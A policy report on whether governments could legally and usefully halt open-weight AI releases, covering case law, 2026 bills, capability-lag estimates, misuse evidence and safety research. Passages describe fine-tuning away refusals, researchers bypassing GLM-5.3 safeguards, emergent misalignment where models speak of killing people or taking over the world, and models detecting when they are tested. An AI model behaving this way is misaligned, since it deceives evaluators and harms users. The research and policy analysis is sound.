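| Strict scrutiny | Would probably fail | Might pass if the evidence was strong |

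A ban based on a model's hazards would be better targeted than one based on training compute, but it might face a harder legal test. A judge would probably treat a compute limit as neutral and apply O'Brien, because the limit takes no account of what a model can say. Testing for hazards may involve asking a model how to make a pathogen and reading its answers, and Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call a ban based on such tests a restriction on content. Lawfare's article disagrees, on the grounds that such a ban restricts weights for what they enable people to do. That reading seems better for hacking, because testers can measure whether an attack works without judging any idea the model expresses.

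Under O'Brien, the ban's weakness is its poor fit. It would stop a large model that had passed every hazard test but allow a smaller, more dangerous one. The developer could also question what the ban would achieve when Chinese companies publish comparable models, since the court in Junger wanted proof that such a rule would work. BIS could answer that developers would still be free to publish papers and source code and to sell hosted access. The lack of such alternatives counted against the government in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Techdirt's *Judge Issues Preliminary Injunction Saying That The US Cannot Block WeChat* (2020) quotes the judge's finding that many Chinese speakers had no other practical way to communicate. The judge thought the ban raised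 serious First Amendment questions even under intermediate scrutiny.

BIS could improve its chances in court by letting developers apply for an exemption. The Lawfare article defended SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have restricted a release only if the developer could not show that the model was reasonably safe. The article argued that courts should uphold the bill, but not a version in which officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it.

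The hold fits its purpose much better, since officials would have evidence about the specific model and would give software companies a set time to fix the flaws that model could find. The main risk is that a court would find the hold's procedures inadequate. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a law on seizing obscene imports by reading into it deadlines that required officials to go to court within 14 days and the court to decide within another 60. A 60-day hold might therefore be short enough, but only if the developer could get a hearing before a judge during that time.

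Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 would have been a poor model for such a hold because it set no end date and provided no way to get a judge's review. The White House's review framework would have similar problems if a court treated it as a licensing scheme, because it was still unpublished in October, according to Conner.

### How far judges defer on national security

Judges often accept the government's account of a security threat, even in speech cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to show that the training would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher think the government could defend limits on open weights in the same way, since a published model would also give such groups useful skills. But the plaintiffs in *Holder*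 wanted to work directly with the groups, and the Court stressed that they could still speak independently. A developer that posts weights for everyone is not working with any terrorist group.

TikTok's second case shows how an act of Congress can strengthen the government's position in court. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The D.C. Circuit (2024) held that the law satisfied even strict scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. The justices gave weight to the government's predictions about how China might use the data of 170 million Americans.

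The TikTok decision would help the government less against an American developer. The justices emphasised that their ruling was narrow and rested on a foreign adversary's control of the app. The law also allowed TikTok to continue under a new owner, whereas an American company told not to publish its weights could not escape the ban by selling itself. And Congress had acted after years of hearings and negotiations. The executive branch had tried to restrict TikTok under IEEPA four years earlier and lost in court.

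Two 2026 rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic reached different results. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California held in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

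The appeals court's reasoning would be hard to apply to open weights, because a developer cannot alter a model that someone else has downloaded. But the ruling suggests that judges will defer to officials who describe a plausible risk. The California ruling suggests that they will defer less when officials seem to be punishing a critic. A developer that had publicly quarrelled with the administration could cite the California ruling to challenge a hold, especially if officials had left a competitor's equally capable model alone. Officials who applied the same published test to every developer would be harder to accuse of retaliation.

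### What the 2026 bills would add

None of the bills before Congress had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing, because it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. In a court case over open weights, the government would no longer have to argue that publishing weights is exporting them, so the exclusion for published material would not matter. The major questions doctrine would be much less of an obstacle, since Congress would have granted the power explicitly. If Congress also held hearings on the dangers, judges would have a record to rely on, as they did with TikTok.

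The act would not remove the First Amendment problem, because courts demand safeguards when a licensing law requires approval before release. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that Congress should build those safeguards into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The most useful safeguard for an open-weight developer would be a deadline after which it could publish unless the government had gone to court.

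The FRONTIER Act began as a bill to require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would let the government block models but would set no binding federal safety standards, which could make a decision to block one harder to defend. The July text, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), did define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A judge could review a decision based on that definition more easily than one based on "national security" alone.

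The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a dangerous model before the developer uploaded it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test every model above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A compute threshold is easier to defend for testing than for a ban, because a developer whose model passed could still publish the weights.

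## What the cases show about stopping or delaying a release

No government in the six cases ordered a developer to keep a finished open-weight model private, so each case is only a partial test of a halt.

| Case | What the government controlled | Before or after publication | Was the developer within reach? | Could others supply an equivalent? | How long the control lasted | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
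| Encryption software | Exports of strong encryption, including code posted online | After, for PGP; before, for most commercial products | Companies, yes; volunteers abroad, no | Yes: foreign companies and free copies of PGP | Through the 1990s; most limits ended in January 2000 | Ordinary foreign users got weaker products; PGP spread anyway |
| Gun files | Files for printing a firearm | After, for the Liberator; before, for later designs | The best-known publisher, yes; anonymous reposters, no | Yes: mirrors of the old files | Since 2013, under changing rules | The publisher held back new files for over three years and now turns away foreign visitors; old files stayed online |
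| 2025 US rule | Weights of the most powerful closed models; open weights exempt | Before, but developers remained free to publish | American developers, yes; foreign ones, partly | Hardly, in BIS's view | Four months, all before exporters had to comply | Nothing measurable |
| June 2026 order | Foreign access to two closed Anthropic models | After launch, but Anthropic still held the weights | Yes | Disputed | 18 days, with partial relief after 14 | Access ended worldwide within hours; Anthropic agreed to more safeguards |
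| Kimi K3 | Nothing specific to K3 by early December | After | No | Weaker open models and stronger closed ones | No control | K3 stayed available; a rule on renting chips may delay its successors |
| China's 2026 draft | Exports of the strongest models, including new open releases | Before | Yes | Partly: American open models trail Chinese ones | Registration since October 2026; no licences yet | Companies registered and kept publishing |

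Those who received orders generally complied. Anthropic switched off its models, Defense Distributed took down its files, and most American software companies sold weaker encryption abroad. All of them had staff and property in the United States. The orders did not stop people who already had copies from sharing them, so PGP and the Liberator stayed online. The Commerce Department could end access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic had never published the weights.

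A successful order achieved less when users could get the same thing elsewhere, as foreign buyers of encryption could. Four days after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, but CAISI judged it significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. So nobody could download an equivalent of Mythos 5 during the 18 days, although Anthropic's American competitors were still selling access to their own models.

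Governments also dropped controls, or chose not to use them, before anyone had defeated them. The Trump administration abandoned the 2025 rule before it applied, and officials left K3 alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington "debated a ban and declined it". China has promised automatic licences, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the ministries announced their draft. In these three cases, officials seem to have worried more about harming their own industry than about whether the control would work.

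The closest thing to a successful delay of an open-weight release was a developer's own decision. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, in mid-August 2026 but at first let only selected security partners use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety testing. A government could require the same, for longer, of any developer it has authority over.

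### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a halt depends on the open-weight lag, the time it takes for a capability of the best closed model to appear in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general benchmark score for comparing models from different years. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

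On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The figure depends on the date used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

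In October 2026, Barry compared models' hacking abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from several tests into one score. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

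In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks like the one K3 later attacked, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, but AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

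The two estimates of the hacking lag are closer than they look, because Epoch measured the lag up to October, while AISI measured it up to the open model's release. If Epoch had measured to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, its estimate would have been about five months.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test used. Epoch AI put the general lag at an average of four months in the first part of 2026, but found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, or on similar ones, so public benchmarks could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka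 adds that closed laboratories may reach a given score with unreleased models before the public sees that score.

### How much time a halt would buy

If a publicly available closed model reaches a dangerous capability today, then on Raschka's figures a Chinese developer will release an open-weight model with the same capability in about three months, and an American developer in about six. People get open access when the first of these models is released, so a halt delays access only if it stops the developer who would have been first.

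| Who halts open releases | First open model with the capability | Delay compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Chinese, after 3 months | None |
| United States only | Chinese, after 3 months | None |
| China only | American, after 6 months | 3 months |
| Both, for 2 months | Chinese, after 5 months | 2 months |
| Both, indefinitely | From a third country, after perhaps 12 months | 9 months |

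The 12 months in the last row is only an illustration. A joint halt lasts until one side ends it or a developer in another country catches up.

Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. If American open models stay as far behind as Ergo was at its release, one of them will reach that level in late February 2027. A Chinese halt that stopped K3.1 Pro would therefore have delayed open access to a model of that level by nearly four months. The table gives three months because it uses the lags on 3 December, when K3.1 Pro had already been out for a month.

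All of this assumes that developers comply, that the lags stay the same, and that dangerous capabilities spread at the same pace as general ones. The last assumption is the weakest. The leading open models in both hacking estimates are Chinese, and neither estimate gives a separate lag for the best American open model, so nobody can repeat the calculation for hacking from these figures.

The estimate that a US-only halt would cause zero delay also holds only while American open models trail Chinese ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic decided to publish the weights of its best model on launch day, an American order against that release would delay open access by three months. The order might also matter for a narrow skill, such as some task in biology, where an American open model was ahead.

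Distillation could change the result in either direction. As Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 suggested, better safeguards against it could lengthen the Chinese lag without any halt. A White House memorandum in April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation did not match the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the hacking abilities of GLM-5.1. American open developers could also use distillation to catch up faster. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that closed laboratories sell them the right to train on closed models' outputs. That would shrink the gap between American and Chinese open models, and a Chinese halt would then gain less than three months.

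Theft would defeat all of these policies, because a rule about what developers may release would not stop someone from stealing a closed model's weights and posting them. Posting them would end the lag for that model in a day.

Developers might also change their schedules. A company that expected a halt could publish early. One that had to wait could keep training and release a stronger model as soon as the halt ended, so a single halt delays one release and leaves the timing of later ones roughly unchanged. To maintain a lead of two extra months, a government would have to delay every capable release by two months.

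How long a joint halt could last depends on countries that currently have little of the necessary hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and one each from France and Britain. A third country would probably need longer than an American developer to build a comparable model, though it could start from the open models already available.

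A joint halt would also require a deal, and China would have more to give up because its open models are better. Hedlin thinks the two governments would agree on standards more easily if both had leading open-weight models, since their promises would then be comparable.

### Evidence of misuse

Tests show what open-weight models could do for an attacker much better than incident reports show what attackers have done with them. In the most realistic test, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues at Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated hacker attacking the Firefox browser (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the fixes reach users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public on the day of each release.

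For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break it.

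Reports of real attacks provide less evidence. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The software that runs an agent can be open source while the model behind it is closed, so the incident may not have involved an open-weight model. Chinese military researchers have also allegedly used Meta's models.

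The shortage of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their logs for abuse and publish what they find, but no company can do this for a model that people run on their own machines. An attacker who used such a model would leave little evidence of which one it was.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and AISI both confirm that users can remove a published model's safeguards. The safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests even when the testers left them in place. The safety group SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

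Z.ai added screening and monitoring to GLM-5.3, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in most of their simulated attacks, while the same methods failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. But AISI, which is not a competitor, found the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro just as weak.

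The low price of using these models adds to the concern. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models whose performance they roughly matched. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore try many more targets.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders of computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders instead of the public in April 2026. Less than five months later came GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider the first open-weight model with similar strengths. They report that the defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities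 in critical software by then.

That figure is the number of flaws found, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. The Firefox experiment also shows that a fix can help an attacker by revealing where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then release them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Work to shorten this gap would still help after a delay ended, whereas a list of old flaws becomes less useful as programmers write new code.

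On Raschka's figures, a Chinese halt would extend the preparation time from three months to six. The extra three months would help a browser maker a lot, but would help much less at a hospital or power company with old equipment that staff can't easily update. They would help even less against biological threats, since few countries could develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time. The case for a short delay is therefore strongest for hacking, especially of widely used software that updates itself.

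Defenders also need models to prepare with. The order against Anthropic cut off Mythos 5 even for organisations using it to protect infrastructure. An order that stopped only the publication of weights would avoid this, provided the developer could still offer hosted access. But it would hurt defenders who need to run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, and researchers who need the weights.

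Some security officials already assume that time is short. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep the capabilities behind such attacks from malicious users. If so, a government that delays a release should finish specific repairs before the delay ends, because it can't count on a second delay.

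### Chokepoints and displacement

The cases support Khawam's point about chokepoints for the period before publication. They provide less evidence on the other two possible chokepoints, large hosting companies and chips.

Hosting rules would work best on models as large as K3. The smaller GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, or about 160 gigabytes at four bits each, so one well-equipped server can run it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that fitted on consumer graphics cards in August 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier. A hosting rule might therefore restrict a given capability for about a year before people could run something similar at home.

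Large hosts could at least watch for attacks, but there is little sign that they do. Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through Z.ai and other companies, and none of them blocked the work on Firefox. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they say it otherwise looked exactly like a real attack.

Restricting chips may delay releases longer than any halt except a joint one. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, it would expect its next major model to slip by at least six months, twice the delay from a Chinese halt on Raschka's figures, although other Chinese companies might fill the gap. The effect is also temporary. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that chip controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead. Chip shortages also force a company to postpone its harmless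 models along with its dangerous ones.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the opposing case that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and smuggled hardware. Use that can now be partly audited will move where nobody can audit it, so governments will see less without reducing the danger much. Gomes adds that fine-tuning can also weaken closed models if companies let customers do it, so a ban on publishing weights would address only part of the problem.

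The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but that is about employees ignoring company rules, mostly with services that anyone could use legally. Neither example, nor any of the six cases, measures what people do when a government stops an open-weight release. The point about fine-tuning is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that hosts a model can inspect what customers do to it and close their accounts.

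Some signs of displacement have appeared since the June order, though so far they are mostly advertising. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

A halt can push users to other models only if those models are available. After a US-only halt, users could move to Chinese open models that are better than the American ones they had lost, so Gomes's argument applies in full. Hedlin makes the same point when warning that an American withdrawal would help less safe Chinese models spread. A joint halt would be different because there would be no new open models to switch to. People would still have the older ones, but those would fall further behind the frontier every month.

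Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into chips so that owners could prove what they were running without revealing the details. Chips without such safeguards will stay in use for years, so this would not help with the next few releases. Gomes also describes a more immediate option: combining restrictions with subsidised, monitored cloud access. A government that held back a model's weights could pay for hosted access to the same model in the meantime. That would keep many legitimate users on a service monitored for misuse, but people trying to avoid oversight would still use whatever they could download.

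## What safety researchers would lose and what could replace it

AI safety researchers study why models behave badly, how to test them and how to make them harder to misuse. Hosted access is enough for some of this work, such as looking for jailbreaks or measuring a model's hacking skills, because the researcher only has to send text to the model and read its answers.

Other work needs the weights. A researcher who has them can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and change them to see how the answer changes. They can retrain the model in any way they like and test whether its safeguards survive. They can also keep an exact copy so someone else can repeat the experiment years later. Developers of closed models retire old versions, after which outsiders can't check results that depend on them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific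 Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can.

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed the weights. In 67 per cent of those papers the researchers fine-tuned a model, and in 27 per cent they examined its internals. In 137 other papers, which used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them. The sample covered every kind of research, and there appears to be no similar count for safety research alone.

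Judging a model by its answers is also becoming less reliable, because some models can detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Researchers with access to a model's activations can partly suppress this awareness and can find problems that don't show up in its answers. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations often revealed substantial bias where ordinary tests had shown little.

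### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by talking about killing people or taking over the world.

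GPT-4o is a closed model, so the researchers trained it through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and OpenAI trains the model. They also tested open models and found the effect most clearly in one from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational.

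Researchers discovered the effect through hosted access, but explaining it required access to the model's internals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, could examine GPT-4o's internals because they worked at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training and tested the effect of turning each one up. Turning up a feature that represented a "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.

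Researchers outside OpenAI could not repeat that experiment on GPT-4o, but they could look for something similar in open models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained models developed almost the same change in their activations, a result that fits OpenAI's explanation.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows how much more researchers can do when they have a model's weights. The researchers repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. The researchers saved a copy of each open model every five training steps, and found that in the runs that went wrong, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before misalignment appeared.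 A developer could therefore often avoid the problem by stopping early. OpenAI's service did not give the researchers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they could only make each training step smaller, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to question earlier results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers explained most of why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples realigned GPT-4o, so that result is worth checking for the same flaw.

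### Safeguards that survive retraining

Most safeguards teach a model to refuse dangerous requests but leave the dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone with the weights can retrain the model to use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned that knowledge.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training data. With the looser filter, a small AI model rechecked flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This check used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter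 model.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material, reduced this weakness. No model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant documents.

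A ban on publishing the largest models would not have prevented this experiment. By BIS's method of counting, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold in the 2025 rule. But the experiment does not show whether filtering would work on a model large enough to be dangerous.

Independent testing is especially important for safeguards because their inventors tend to overrate them. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that inventors often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Its developers created a common set of tests and used it to run nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites an attack on "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, in which fine-tuning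 on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the removal.

A safeguard that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may still not stop a determined attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it is uncertain how well these safeguards work against real attackers. Better safeguards would weaken the case for halting open-weight releases, but independent researchers need access to model weights to test them.

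### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

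First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused them. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory instructions that contained deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

The altered model scored lower than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by a point. The two did about equally well on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The extra hacking training made little difference, and without hints the model failed every test on a simulated network.

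OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even a retrained version of gpt-oss did not reach the High level, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. They also warned that successive releases could each add little risk but together become dangerous.

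The tests gave a less encouraging result for data filtering than *Deep Ignorance* did. OpenAI had used only about half of the material in several biology datasets, but gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. Casper and colleagues think how well filtering works may depend on how developers do it. OpenAI's cut was much milder than removing nearly every relevant document.

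Developers can run tests like these without publishing the weights, so the tests could continue during a halt. A government could also make them a condition of release. Few developers seem to do them voluntarily. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile retraining before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four testing practices the paper recommends, and most followed none. Outside researchers therefore have to do much of this testing after release.

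### When an older model is good enough

Researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded, so a halt would cost them little at first and more as those models aged.

Researchers currently move to new models quickly. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific papers to find those that used a language model. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used several model families, 87 per cent included an open-weight one. Meta's Llama appeared in 59 per cent of such papers in 2024 and 41 per cent in 2026, by which time Qwen had risen to 62 per cent. Among papers that used a single family, 44 per cent used an open-weight one, and about three fifths of those used a Chinese one. These figures cover all of science, not just safety research, but they suggest that researchers would keep most of the new models they use if only the US halted releases, and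 would lose most of them if China joined the halt.

Many researchers who study models' internals would hardly notice a halt at first. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers in this field. Of those published since February 2023, 61 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard test of general knowledge, though much better open models were available. They think cost and engineering difficulties partly explain this.

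Whether an old or small model is good enough depends on the question.

| Question | Would an older or smaller model do? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model represent an idea internally? | Often | Researchers can examine a small model in detail and check the result on others |
| Can data filtering keep a model ignorant? | For a first test | Larger models may learn the same facts from fewer documents |
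| When does training on insecure code cause wider misalignment? | Not reliably | Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in open models above 200 billion parameters |
| Can a model tell that it is in a test? | Only in part | This ability grows with size among open models |
| Does removing knowledge make a capable model safe? | No | A model that learns well from its prompt can pick the knowledge up again |
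| How much would a new model help an attacker? | No | The answer depends on that model's abilities |

Some researchers want recent models but not the largest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a November study of emergent misalignment, used the newest suitable release from each of four open families, including Qwen3.8-27B from August. It included only models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and excluded those that, like Kimi K3, use only some of their parameters for each token, because the results would be hard to compare. A halt on the very largest models would not have affected this study. But Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in two open models, and both were too large for this study and had the excluded design.

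### Possible substitutes for published weights

Some outside researchers now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

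These assessors can study leading closed models more closely than most outsiders can. But the companies choose who gets access, and the agreements cover only four organisations. This excludes a doctoral student with an unusual idea and anyone who wants to repeat an assessor's experiment independently.

Government institutes are a second substitute. *Deep Ignorance* had ten authors, seven of whom worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, so government staff can do fundamental research as well as test new models. The British and American institutes also published their assessment of Kimi K3. But governments decide what their institutes study and publish. The tests that the White House ordered in June are classified, so outsiders may never be able to check results based on them. Researchers who study subjects that interest a security agency less, such as bias, may also find it harder to get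 help.

A government or developer could instead give weights to vetted researchers. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, suggests that only verified users might get the weights of some future models, for approved purposes, much as hospitals and universities restrict access to medical data. It does not specify what these users could publish. Vetted access could support almost all the research that open weights do, including retraining, but one careless or dishonest user could end the halt by posting the weights online.

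If the weights were controlled technology, the deemed-export rules could also shut out many foreign researchers in American laboratories. Researchers in China would probably get no access. In Miller and colleagues' sample, 38 per cent of the papers that used open models had authors at Chinese organisations.

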